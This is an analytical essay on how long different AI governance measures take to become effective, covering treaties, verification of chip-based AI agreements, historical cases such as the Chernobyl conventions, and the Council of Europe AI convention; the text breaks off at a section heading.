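# Which AI Governance Measures Need Long Lead Times and Which Can Be Deferred

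## What is a lead time, and why can some of it not be shortened?

AI governance is the rules, agreements and institutions that governments and companies use to try to steer how people develop and use artificial intelligence. Much of it concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which a small number of companies build. Most argument in the field is about which rules would be wise, but how long a rule takes to set up also matters, because governments must repeatedly choose whether to start a measure now or wait for better evidence of danger. A company can change its own safety policy in a few weeks, while a treaty with an inspection system can take years, sometimes decades. A government that waits for clear evidence before starting on such a treaty may get it too late.

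The lead time of a measure is the time from the decision to pursue it until it works in practice. A signed treaty is still in its lead time if nobody can yet check whether the parties obey it, and so is a law whose regulator has no staff.

Six kinds of measure come up again and again in proposals for governing AI.

| Measure | Whose agreement it needs | When its lead time ends |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty: a binding agreement between states | Every state that joins, usually the government and then the legislature | The parties keep to it and would notice if one of them did not |
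| Verification system: the technical and human means by which parties check that others keep an agreement | The states or companies that must open their sites and machines | Inspectors and devices produce results that the parties believe |
| Technical standard: a common written specification, for example of how to test a model | The members of a standards body | Developers and auditors use it |
| Law | A legislature | A regulator or court can enforce it |
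| Expert agency: a public body with its own technical staff | Whoever funds it and grants its powers | Its staff can test a frontier model and judge the result |
| Company norm: a safety practice that a developer adopts voluntarily, such as a published frontier safety framework | The company's leadership | The company's staff follow it |

A full lead time has up to six stages. The parties agree that they want the measure, someone drafts a text, and whoever has the authority adopts it by vote or signature. Entry into force, the date on which a treaty or law becomes legally binding, often comes much later. An organisation then hires and trains people, and those people begin the work. The time is rarely divided evenly among these stages. An expert agency can be formally established within days of the decision but need years to build its expertise. A single memo may take a company norm from agreement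 to operation. Stages can also overlap. For example, a ministry with spare money can recruit while parliament is still debating the bill.

### The pacing problem

The worry that governance cannot keep up with technology predates the current AI boom. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, calls it the pacing problem and defines it briefly in ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018): "the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation." In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, Marchant (2011) argues that technologies are developing ever faster while legal oversight is, if anything, slowing down, because legislatures are gridlocked, regulation has ossified and courts are slow. Some problems then fall under obsolete rules and others under no rules at all. These need different remedies,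 since making rules easier to amend helps only where a rule already exists.

Rules go stale because drafters describe the technology that exists at the time, and the technology then changes. Andrew Askland gives the example of privacy law in his introduction to *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011). He considers whether society should accept the gap between technology and oversight, but concludes that doing so would cause substantial harm, since a legislature or court that misunderstands the facts cannot apply its principles to them.

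The European Union's AI Act is the usual example of slow lawmaking on AI. *The closing window for AI governance*, an analysis by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, says the Act took over three years to pass and will be difficult to amend. It also calls the EU's efforts possibly premature, because they may lock institutions into a course that does not fit how AI develops. A law can be both slow and premature because the technology has time to change during three years of drafting and bargaining, and the finished law may still bind regulators to an early guess.

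Two events in November 2026 suggest how fast AI is now advancing. On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. The previous record was 169, and *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that the new score was higher than the earlier trend predicted. Eleven days later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that dates from 1859. The proof came within 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step (Golden, 2026, *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*).

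The rate of AI progress is the most useful figure for thinking about lead times. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. If that held across the field, a law that takes three years would span six years' worth of progress at the old rate, or between about four and nine years' worth over METR's whole range. However, the estimate covers only one company, and outsiders can do little to check it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

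However, rapid gains on benchmarks and in mathematics don't show that the situations a rule is meant for will arrive equally fast. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from the daily work of the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

Even so, the mismatch probably grows as AI speeds up other research. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) point out that speeding up technology has much the same effect as slowing down everything that doesn't speed up with it, including human thought and institutional schedules. They ask the reader to imagine the same technological change from 1925 to 2025, but with everyone awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day. People would have had to make the same decisions in about a tenth of the time.

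The pacing problem is a claim about relative speed, and does not by itself show that governance has to be slow. Some of the delay is compressible time, the part of a lead time that more money, staff or political urgency can shorten. A government that cares enough can eliminate this part when the need arises. The rest of the delay has causes that are harder to remove.

### What resists compression

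Some steps need the results of earlier steps. Nobody can test a monitoring device before it is built, or train inspectors on a procedure that does not yet exist. Adding people to the later step does not help, because they would have nothing to work on until the earlier one is done.

The time it takes to get consent can in principle be shortened, but no one party controls whether that happens, so a plan can't safely rely on it. A treaty needs the agreement of governments that answer to different publics, and often of their legislatures as well. One country can't make another's parliament vote by spending more money or adding staff. But if a shock makes every party want the same thing, bargaining that had dragged on for years may end in weeks.

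Waiting periods fixed by law may be the easiest part of a lead time to manage, although they seem the most rigid. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must give at least 15 calendar days' notice of an advisory committee meeting. In 2020, the meeting on emergency authorisation of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine took place almost a month after the company announced its final trial results. MacAskill and Moorhouse offer the notice rule as a possible reason, but it accounts for at most about half of the gap. An agency can often prevent such a wait from adding delay by starting it early, for example by announcing a meeting before the results are in. A legislature can also shorten the waiting period, although changing the law also takes time.

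The speed of physical production varies a great deal. Bogaart and colleagues report that Broadcom, which produces Google's AI chips, doubled the computing power it shipped from one quarter of 2026 to the next. That is very fast for hardware, but Broadcom already had a design, a supply chain and a customer. Work on a tamper-proof monitor for data centres, which some verification proposals call for, would start without any of these, and money spent on a production line does little until the design is finished.

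That leaves skill and trust, which people build mostly through practice. The best account of why rushing them fails comes from research on business strategy.

### Assets that nobody can buy

In *Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage*, Dierickx and Cool (1989) examine why a company cannot just buy whatever makes its rival successful. Part of their answer is that many important assets are not for sale. A firm builds a reputation for quality, the loyalty of its dealers and skills specific to the firm by following consistent policies for a long time. They compare such an asset to water in a bathtub, where the flow from the tap is current spending, the water level is the stock built up so far, and a leak is decay. A company can increase its spending at once, but the stock takes time to build up.

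Their term for the penalty on haste is "time compression diseconomies". The mechanism is the ordinary law of diminishing returns, applied with time as the input that stays fixed. Write K(r, T) for the know-how that a firm gains by spending at rate r over a period T. Then

K(r, T) > K(2r, T/2)

even though the total outlay, r × T, is the same on both sides. A student on a one-year business degree learns less than one on a two-year degree, even if the school doubles every input except time. Crash research programmes likewise tend to achieve less than programmes that spread their spending over more years. For research spending Dierickx and Cool can cite empirical work from the 1960s. The business degree is only an illustration, as is their best-known example, an English lawn that needs good soil, seed, water, mowing and five centuries.

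Later work explains the rising cost of speed. A formal model in *The Timing of Resource Development and Sustainable Competitive Advantage* derives it from diminishing returns to effort, and an entry in the *Palgrave Encyclopedia of Strategic Management* adds two more causes, cycle time and limits on what an organisation can absorb. Both seem to fit government well. A testing unit of ten people cannot put two hundred recruits to good use in a month. And if its staff learn mainly by testing new models, companies' release dates limit how fast they learn, whatever the budget.

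The theory was written about companies, but it also applies to the skill of an expert agency and to the trust between inspectors and the people they inspect. Dierickx and Cool quote the economist Kenneth Arrow's point that anyone who has to buy trust already has doubts about what they have bought. The theory does not apply to votes and signatures, because nothing accumulates there. A legislature can pass in one day a bill that it has ignored for ten years, and the bill is no less valid in law. Dierickx and Cool also warn in a footnote that many processes of accumulation lack the properties they describe.

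In theory, haste is expensive but not impossible, and a frightened government may be willing to pay for it. Winter and Bullock (2026) argue in *Radical Optionality* that governments should be willing to spend an almost unlimited amount on preparing to regulate advanced AI, but even they expect that recruiting scarce experts, setting up secure testing and designing lawful powers will take years. Governments can gain general expertise quickly by hiring people whom AI companies have already trained, though these recruits must still learn the agency's own powers, procedures and security rules. One drawback of building expertise early is that governments must keep paying to maintain it, because a team that tests nothing for five years loses its edge.

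Sometimes a different asset can replace the one that is slow to build. Xerox had a large service network that rivals could not quickly copy, so Canon designed copiers that needed less service. The equivalent in arms control would be to invent a device whose readings both sides can check for themselves, so that the agreement depends less on trust.

### Adding people to a late project

Brooks's law is that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." The software engineer Fred Brooks proposed it in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), while admitting that he was "oversimplifying outrageously". He was criticizing the practice of measuring work in man-months, which treats people and months as interchangeable. They are interchangeable in reaping wheat, where each worker can take a strip of the field without talking to the others, but adding people does nothing to shorten a pregnancy.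 Most complex projects fall in between, because the work can be divided but dividing it creates the extra work of training and coordination. The effort of training grows in proportion to the number of newcomers. If every worker has to coordinate with every other, n workers form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so three people have three times as many pairs as two, and four people have six times as many.

In an example from Brooks, a manager estimates a job at 12 man-months and gives it to three people for four months. The first quarter of the work takes two months instead of one, which leaves 9 man-months of work and two months to do it in. That would take 4.5 people, so the manager adds two to the existing three. One of the original three spends the third month training the newcomers, so only the other two do planned work that month. That leaves 7 man-months of work, and five people can do only 5 in the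 remaining month. The job must also be divided into five parts instead of the planned three, which wastes some finished work and lengthens the final testing. With that included, the project finishes as late as it would have without the new staff.

Public institutions do plenty of work like this, such as drafting a technical standard or writing the rules under a new law. The parts of such work depend on each other, and a latecomer needs to learn why the group rejected the obvious options. Other tasks, such as sorting public comments, translating a treaty text or visiting a long list of similar sites, go faster with more people, and Brooks's law does not cover them. The law also concerns projects that are already late. People who join at the beginning are trained before the schedule is tight, which is a reason to staff an agency before anyone urgently needs it.

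Brooks makes another point that may matter more for governments than his law does. A customer's urgency can determine the promised completion date but not the actual one. Managers who cannot move the date usually cut the task, either openly or by letting design be rushed and testing go unfinished. If a legislature orders a regulator to be ready in six months, the regulator may well open on time, but it may not yet be able to judge a frontier model. This is why the definition of lead time extends past an institution's official opening to the point where it works in practice.

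### A worked example

Causes of delay combine in a way that is easy to get wrong, because steps that run side by side do not add up. Planners use the term critical path for the longest chain of steps that must follow one another; it sets the earliest possible finish. Take an invented treaty that limits some kind of AI development and needs monitoring equipment in data centres. Negotiation takes 24 months and ratification, the formal consent of each state, another 18. Research on verification takes 30 months and runs in parallel. Installing the equipment takes 12 months, and it cannot start until the treaty is in force and the research is complete. In months, then:

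total = max(negotiation + ratification, research) + installation = max(24 + 18, 30) + 12 = 54

The political steps take 42 months and, together with installation, form the critical path. Research finishes a year before anyone needs it. If a crisis frightened every government into negotiating and ratifying within 6 months, the political steps would take 36 months less, but the total would fall by only 12 months, to 42, because installation would have to wait for the research. If researchers had finished before the crisis, the total would be 6 + 12 = 18 months.

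| Situation | Negotiation and ratification | Research still to do | Installation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal politics, nothing prepared | 42 | 30 | 12 | 54 |
| Normal politics, research done beforehand | 42 | 0 | 12 | 54 |
| Crisis, nothing prepared | 6 | 30 | 12 | 42 |
| Crisis, research done beforehand | 6 | 0 | 12 | 18 |

Finishing the research early saves two years in the crisis but no time under normal politics, so an official who looked only at the ordinary schedule could reasonably cut its budget. The saving is the same if only 24 of the 30 months of work are done beforehand, because the last 6 can run alongside the negotiations, and the total is still 18 months. This kind of research is a preparatory step, meaning inexpensive, reversible work, such as a draft text or a pilot, that shortens a later lead time without imposing a rule on anyone.

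The example is optimistic in a few respects. It treats every duration as known. It assumes that researchers can settle on a design without knowing what the treaty will say, although negotiators might well agree on limits that the equipment cannot measure. The 6-month figure also depends on political will, which is not guaranteed.

### The test for deferral

Whether 18 or 42 months is quick enough depends on the warning time, which is the interval between a sign of danger that governments would act on and the moment when the measure has to be working. A measure can be deferred if its remaining lead time is shorter than the expected warning time. If the lead time is longer, governments that wait for the sign will be late, however hard they work afterwards.

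The remaining lead time in this comparison is the time a measure would still need after the warning sign appears, allowing for any preparation already done and any steps that alarm would speed up. Using the ordinary 54 months would make the treaty in the example look more urgent than it is. The warning time starts with a sign that governments would act on, which may come long after the first sign that worried a specialist.

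Warning time is much the harder of the two to estimate, and it depends partly on how well anyone can measure what AI systems can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure METR uses, which is the length of task, as timed on human experts, that a model completes in half of its attempts. As models complete longer tasks, someone has to time humans on longer tasks too. By November 2026, METR researchers were reporting that capabilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). If measurement falls behind, the sign comes later and the warning time shrinks, even though the danger is the same.

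An average can mislead here too. Suppose governments expect 24 months of warning. The invented treaty would take 42 months with nothing prepared, which is too long, but only 18 with the research done, which is soon enough. But if the 24 months are an average over cases in which the warning might be three years or only one, the prepared treaty would still come six months late in the one-year case. A government that can't accept that would have to do more in advance, perhaps by installing some of the equipment in a pilot, or open negotiations before any warning sign appears.

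## How long do treaties take, and what made a few of them quick?

A treaty's lead time includes both negotiation and the wait for entry into force. Negotiation ends when states adopt a text or open it for signature, and the wait usually ends when enough of them have ratified it. The table shows the two periods separately for ten treaties, most of them about weapons, nuclear safety or AI.

| Treaty | Talks begin | Text adopted or opened for signature | In force | Negotiation | Wait for entry into force |
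|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | October 1958 | August 1963 | October 1963 | 4 years 9 months | 2 months |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | August 1965 | July 1968 | March 1970 | Nearly 3 years | 1 year 8 months |
| Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material | 1975 | 1979 | February 1987 | About 4 years | Over 7 years |
| Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident | May 1986 | September 1986 | October 1986 | 4 months | 1 month |
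| Montreal Protocol | December 1986 | September 1987 | January 1989 | 9 months | 1 year 3 months |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1980 | January 1993 | April 1997 | Nearly 13 years | 4 years 3 months |
| Convention on Nuclear Safety | September 1991 | September 1994 | October 1996 | 3 years | 2 years 1 month |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | January 1994 | September 1996 | Not in force | 2 years 8 months | Over 30 years so far |
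| Council of Europe convention on AI | June 2022 | September 2024 | Not in force | 2 years 3 months | Over 2 years so far |
| WHO Pandemic Agreement | December 2021 | May 2025 | Not in force | 3 years 5 months | Over 18 months so far |

The starting dates involve some judgement. For the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states gave up the option of nuclear weapons, the count begins with the first US draft, although the UN General Assembly had called for such an agreement in 1961. The row on nuclear material begins with a 1975 conference that recognised the possibility of a convention, but the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body for civil nuclear power, had issued recommendations on the subject in 1972. The Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, looks very fast partly because states had already spent 1982 to 1985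 negotiating a framework convention that limited no chemicals.

A treaty that is negotiated quickly can still take a long time to enter into force. States negotiated the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in under three years, but it cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it, and several of them have refused. The Montreal Protocol needed only 11 ratifications, provided that those states accounted for two thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controls. The member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted the main text of the Pandemic Agreement but postponed an annex on sharing pathogen samples and the benefits that come from them. Nobody could sign the agreement until they had adopted the annex, and it then needs 60 ratifications to enter into force.

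A larger sample comes from Knowledge Ecology International (KEI), a group that works mainly on intellectual property, which lists the years from agreement to entry into force for 50 treaties. The 21 treaties that are not primarily about intellectual property took a mean of 3.42 years and a median of 1.86. The 29 on intellectual property took a mean of 4.13 years and a median of 3.56. A few very slow treaties, such as the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties at 10.68 years, pull the means up.

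KEI lists the treaty banning anti-personnel mines as entering into force in 2009, but it did so in 1999. Correcting this lowers the first group's mean to about 2.9 years. A larger problem is that the averages leave out treaties not yet in force, since these have no duration. Only 19 of the 21 treaties in the first group and 24 of the 29 in the second have a figure. The missing ones are mostly slow treaties, so the averages are too low. One of them, a convention on which courts may hear international commercial disputes, entered into force in 2015, more than ten years after its adoption. Including it raises the first group's corrected mean to about 3.3 years. Hardly any of the 50 treaties deal with weapons, and the averages exclude negotiation time.

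How long a treaty is delayed seems to depend more on how much states want it than on how many ratifications it requires. In the same list, the Convention on the Rights of the Child needed 20 ratifications and had them within ten months, while a 1961 convention on new plant varieties needed three and took almost seven years.

### The Chernobyl conventions

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in the Soviet Union. The IAEA received no official notice for two days, according to *Nuclear Power Safety*, a report by the US General Accounting Office. By then radiation had spread over much of Europe. Western governments were angry about the delay, and within weeks many IAEA members agreed they needed a binding duty to report accidents and a framework for emergency help.

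The official record is in the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). On 21 May the agency's Board of Governors decided to convene government experts. Experts from 62 states met in Vienna on 21 July and had agreed on two draft conventions by 15 August. This took a little under four weeks, though Watanabe's *Multilateral conventions*, a 1987 overview in the IAEA's bulletin, gives it as "within five weeks". A special session of the agency's General Conference adopted both texts on 26 September. The Convention on Early Notification entered into force on 27 October, six months and a day after the Chernobyl accident, and the convention on assistance followed on 26 February 1987.

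Drafting took only 25 of the 153 days between the accident and adoption. Most of the rest was spent waiting, with 61 days between the Board's decision and the experts' first session, and 38 between the completion of the drafts and the Board's meeting on 22 September. Governments could perhaps have saved another two months by shortening these waits, without drafting any faster.

The experts had earlier plans, agreements and guidelines to build on. The IAEA had a plan for helping members after radiation accidents from 1959, and in 1963 four Nordic states signed a mutual assistance agreement with it. In 1967 the agency circulated model agreements that any two or more states could adopt. Guidelines on emergency assistance followed in 1984, and guidelines on reporting accidents in 1985. According to the General Accounting Office, the Board's instruction in May 1986 was to write conventions incorporating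 these guidelines. Much of the work that summer was therefore to make existing guidance binding.

The guidelines came out of a failed attempt at a treaty. From 1981 to 1984 the United States tried to persuade other countries to negotiate a global convention on emergency response. They declined, since many thought a convention would intrude on matters of national jurisdiction, and some were content with non-binding guidelines. When Chernobyl changed governments' minds, a text from those years was already available. An attempt that comes too early to succeed can apparently still help prepare for a later treaty.

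The guidelines alone had achieved little. The Soviet Union did not follow them after the accident. Its part in writing them is unclear. The Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* reported in 1986 that it had helped draft the guidelines on reporting, but an IAEA official told the US auditors that it had not participated actively. Hans Blix, the agency's director general, said "there is a difference between guidelines and an obligation" when asked whether a treaty would have made a difference in April.

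The conventions also had an unusually low threshold for entry into force. Each needed the consent of only three states and took effect 30 days later. A state could consent by signature alone if its own law allowed, so it didn't have to wait for ratification. It could also declare that it would apply the text provisionally in the meantime. Fifty states signed on the day of adoption, and the Los Angeles Times reported that most countries with nuclear plants promised to observe the notification convention voluntarily until it took effect. But a treaty with a low threshold can be in force without binding the states that matter most. The US Senate had still not ratified either convention when the auditors reported.

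After October 1986, the IAEA still had to develop the capacity to receive and pass on warnings. In April 1987 its officials still lacked details on how they would implement the conventions or how much money they would have, and its emergency unit had three people. The IAEA Bulletin (1998) dates the formal start of its emergency response centre to 1989. A working system therefore took about three years from the accident, compared with six months for a binding text. That estimate slightly overstates the delay for the assistance convention, which Brazil had already invoked in 1987 after a radiological accident in Goiânia.

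### What the quick treaties left out

The US auditors pointed out that neither Chernobyl convention dealt with operating reactors safely or preventing accidents. Both applied only after something had gone wrong. Austria, Finland and West Germany proposed mandatory safety standards, enforced by inspections. Many IAEA members, including the United States, objected that this would infringe on national sovereignty, cost a great deal and have questionable benefits. The US government also feared that states would settle on the weakest standard they could all accept.

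Even the duty to report was narrower than some governments wanted. It did not cover accidents with nuclear weapons, although the five nuclear-weapon states promised to report those voluntarily. It applied only when a release might cross a border and have "radiological safety significance" for another state, which the drafters deliberately left undefined. France and Italy worried that a government could use this vagueness to repeat the Soviet delay. The US State Department answered that a numerical threshold would require almost instant calculations from poor data, and might discourage prompt reporting. The conference referred proposals for a stronger text to the Board for later discussion. Blix called the result "the common denominator that was achievable today."

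Preventing accidents was a harder subject, and the treaty on it took longer. Formal work on the Convention on Nuclear Safety began in September 1991. The IAEA Bulletin lists seven meetings of an expert group between May 1992 and early 1994, then a diplomatic conference, signature in September 1994 and entry into force in October 1996, more than ten years after Chernobyl. That was five years from the start of formal work, whereas the same agency, responding to the same disaster, needed only four months for the treaty on sending warnings. This convention, too, avoids detailed standards. Its parties report on their own safety measures and review one another's, and they scheduled the first review meeting for April 1999.

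The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 was quick for a similar reason. Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States had been negotiating over nuclear tests since October 1958 but had failed to agree on underground tests, which are hard to tell from earthquakes without on-site inspections. In July 1963, nine months after the Cuban missile crisis, they set underground tests aside and negotiated a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Each side could detect those tests from a distance, so none had to admit foreign inspectors. Working from a Western draft of August 1962, the negotiators in Moscow settled the treaty in ten days, and it was in force by 10 October. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which covers underground tests, was not adopted until 1996 and is still not in force.

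There was an existing draft in the Chernobyl case, but the convention on protecting nuclear material suggests that preparation alone does not make a treaty fast. The IAEA's 1972 recommendations had already sorted such material into categories by how dangerous it was, and the convention uses the same idea. States still took until 1979 to adopt it and until 1987 to bring it into force. No disaster made them hurry, and they had required 21 ratifications for it to take effect.

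In both of the fastest cases, governments had a recent fright, a text to start from and a willingness to drop whatever they could not agree on. Two cases are too few to separate the effects of these three conditions. The nuclear material convention suggests that a starting text does little by itself to speed up a treaty, and the ten-year wait for the Convention on Nuclear Safety suggests the same about a fright. For AI, the willingness to drop disputed provisions may matter most. A treaty obliging states to report serious AI accidents would resemble the notification convention. A limit on training frontier models would be closer to the underground test ban, since it would bind states in ordinary times and they would need some way to check on one another.

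### The Council of Europe's AI convention

One binding treaty on AI already exists, and it was not negotiated in a rush. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the European Union, set up a committee in September 2019 with a two-year mandate to study whether a treaty was feasible, according to ALLAI's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on AI* (2024). A second committee negotiated the text from June 2022 to March 2024. Ministers adopted it on 17 May 2024, and it opened for signature on 5 September, five years after the first committee was set up. Drafting took less than two of those years, which is respectable for a group of 46 members, the EU and 11 other states.

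The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. It then enters into force on the first day of the month after a further three months have passed. By June 2026 it had 21 signatories, but only the European Union had ratified it, on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The EU is not a member state of the Council of Europe, so at least three of the four remaining ratifications must come from countries that are.

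The convention was not in force in late October 2026, although several websites say otherwise. Werner (2024), in *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*, added an update in August 2025 saying that the convention had passed the threshold and would enter into force that November. The update lists Britain, France and Norway among the states that had ratified. But the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, a government record, still showed the EU as the only party to have ratified in late October 2026. It shows that Britain and Norway have only signed and that France has not signed. The database's change log, *Kaderverdrag van de Raad van Europa over artificiële intelligentie en de mensenrechten*, has no entry after 29 June, and new signatures and ratifications have taken up to a month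 to appear there. Even if four more states ratified in the last days of September and had not yet been recorded, the convention could not be in force before January 2027.

The EU's own ratification is a good measure of how long procedure alone takes, because it did not depend on passing a new law. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) explains that the EU would carry out the convention through its AI Act, which was already law. Ratification still took 20 months from signature. The Commission made its proposal on 3 June 2025, nine months after signature, and the European Parliament consented nine months later, on 11 March 2026. Adopting the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026) and depositing the ratification took the last two months.

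Switzerland will take longer, although its government wants to join. The government decided to ratify in February 2025 and signed the next month, but Swiss law has to change before it can ratify. The Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Regulation of AI* set a target of the end of 2026 for putting a draft law out to consultation. By October 2026 the target had moved to spring 2027, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The first public draft will therefore come more than two years after the decision to ratify, and parliament has yet to debate the law.

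The treaty requires fairly little of AI developers. It sets out principles such as transparency, privacy and non-discrimination for the use of AI by public authorities. Each party may either apply the same obligations to private companies or take "other appropriate measures". The treaty excludes national defence, activities related to national security, and most research and development on unreleased systems. A state could ratify it without regulating the training of frontier models at all. If a treaty this mild takes more than seven years from the first feasibility study to entry into force, one that restricted the most valuable work of the largest AI companies would probably not move faster in normal politics.

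### Bodies that need no ratification

The United Nations has taken a quicker route. It went from committing to a scientific panel on AI to appointing the panel's members in less time than the EU needed to ratify a convention it had already signed. UN members made the commitment in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, which also promised a regular Global Dialogue on AI governance. The General Assembly established both by resolution eleven months later, on 26 August 2025. In February 2026 it appointed the panel's 40 members over the objections of the United States, and it had scheduled the first Dialogue for July 2026 in Geneva.

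Because the Assembly decides by vote, no parliament had to ratify anything and one unwilling government could not hold up the rest. For the same reason, neither the panel nor the Dialogue can oblige anyone to do anything. The panel summarises research, the Dialogue gives governments and others a place to discuss it, and both deal only with non-military AI. A better precedent for them than a fast treaty is the IAEA's work on accidents before 1986, when experts agreed on terms and wrote guidance that states were free to ignore. Drafters used that work once states wanted something binding. It is uncertain whether the UN panel will produce anything that a drafter could use, since its job is to assess evidence and nobody has asked it for model clauses.

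### Slow or unwilling?

The table includes only treaties that produced a text, because failed attempts have no duration to report. Before Chernobyl, the US campaign of 1981 to 1984 would have counted as a failure. States also worked from 1995 on adding inspections to the ban on biological weapons, but that effort failed when the United States rejected the draft in 2001. The average of three or four years therefore covers only treaties that enough states wanted.

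A state may be late to join a treaty because its ratification procedure is slow or because it does not want to join, and the length of the delay alone does not show which. A useful test is whether the state would join if the procedure took no time. Switzerland presumably would join the AI convention. The US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1999, so the decades since then do not measure how long ratification takes. Other cases are harder to classify. The United States signed the AI convention four months before a change of administration and has not ratified it, which could fit either explanation, though its opposition to the UN panel suggests unwillingness.

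More staff and earlier drafting can help with slowness. Unwillingness depends on what each state expects to gain or lose. Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a working paper on failures of coordination, argues that AI development has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma when certain payoff conditions hold. Take N developers or states, each of which either restrains itself (C) or races ahead (D), and let k be the number of others that restrain themselves. Write u for what one of them gains. The conditions are

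u(D, k) > u(C, k) for every k from 0 to N − 1

u(C, N − 1) > u(D, 0)

The first line means that each party does better by racing, whatever the others do. The second means that everyone would still prefer universal restraint to a universal race. If both hold and the parties choose only once, they all race, even if treaties can be signed faster. Dasdan also compares AI with past arms control on eight dimensions and judges the conditions less favourable for AI on most of them. That comparison is qualitative, and Dasdan describes the index that ranks AI above climate change and nuclear weapons as heuristic.

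The first condition may well be too strong. Dasdan notes that the political scientist Robert Jervis also analysed arms races as a stag hunt, in which a state prefers restraint as long as it expects the others to restrain themselves:

u(C, N − 1) > u(D, N − 1)

In that case, states stay out because they do not trust one another, and a credible way to check compliance could change their minds. Similarly, repeated interaction can sustain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma if the parties are patient enough and can detect and punish cheating. The test bans fit this reading reasonably well. The nuclear powers soon agreed to stop the tests they could observe from afar, but held back for decades on the others. So some of the apparent unwillingness to sign an AI treaty may be due to the time needed to develop verification, and people can start shortening that wait before any government changes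 its mind.

The Chernobyl conventions suggest that once a warning has made governments willing, they still need about six months to agree on a binding text, if the subject is narrow and most of the drafting is done, and about three years to get a working system. The Convention on Nuclear Safety took five years from the start of formal work to entry into force, and its first review came after that. An AI treaty with real limits would probably be closer to the Convention on Nuclear Safety than to the Chernobyl conventions, and unlike any of them it would depend on inspections. These figures also assume that the warning is persuasive enough, and Chernobyl itself did not persuade governments to accept binding safety standards.

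## How long would it take to build ways of checking an AI agreement?

An agreement that limited frontier AI would need checks on where AI chips are and on what large data centres do with them. AI chips are the specialised processors used to train and run AI models. They are easier to check than software and data, which anyone can copy and hide, because a frontier model needs many thousands of chips, which fill large buildings and come from very few factories. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, therefore builds its proposals around chips, as does most other work on the subject.

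*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) breaks the task into four checks. The owner of a data centre first declares its chips and what it has used them for. Inspectors then have to establish that the declared work happened as described, that it obeyed the rules, that the declared chips did nothing else on a large scale (thousands of high-end chips running for several months), and that there are no undeclared data centres. A cheat needs to get past only one check and will choose the weakest, so excellent monitoring of known data centres achieves little if nobody looks for hidden ones.

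The time needed to build ways of checking an AI agreement depends on the agreement. Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that states could already verify a deal to pool AI resources for a common goal. They thought states could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. They expected detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons to remain hard to verify even then. Their assumptions were deliberately pessimistic, for example that developers can spread training over many small data centres with little loss.

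*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes checks on US chip exports that could work within about a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates lead times for monitoring hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) ranks 20 hardware mechanisms by readiness and finds that the ones a treaty would need most are the least mature. All the estimates are informed guesses, because nobody has built a full system for checking an AI agreement.

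| Method | Main use | Published estimate | Probable slowest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections | Counting chips at known sites | Immediate, given access (Scher and Thiergart) | Acceptance by rival states |
| Chip registry with random recalls | Detecting smuggled chips | About 1 year (Avellar and Grunewald) | Tracing chips already sold |
| Location check by signal delay | Detecting smuggled chips | About 1 year (Avellar and Grunewald) | Getting governments to require it |
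| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Detecting any violation that many people know about | Little preparation (Baker and colleagues) | Acceptance by rival states |
| Monitoring devices added to existing chips | Checking what chips compute | 1–3 years (Scher and Thiergart) | Research and security testing |
| Functions built into new chips | Checking or limiting what chips compute | 2–5 years (Scher and Thiergart); 5½–8 years (an estimate cited by Ansari) | Chip design, then replacement of old chips |

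### Finding the chips

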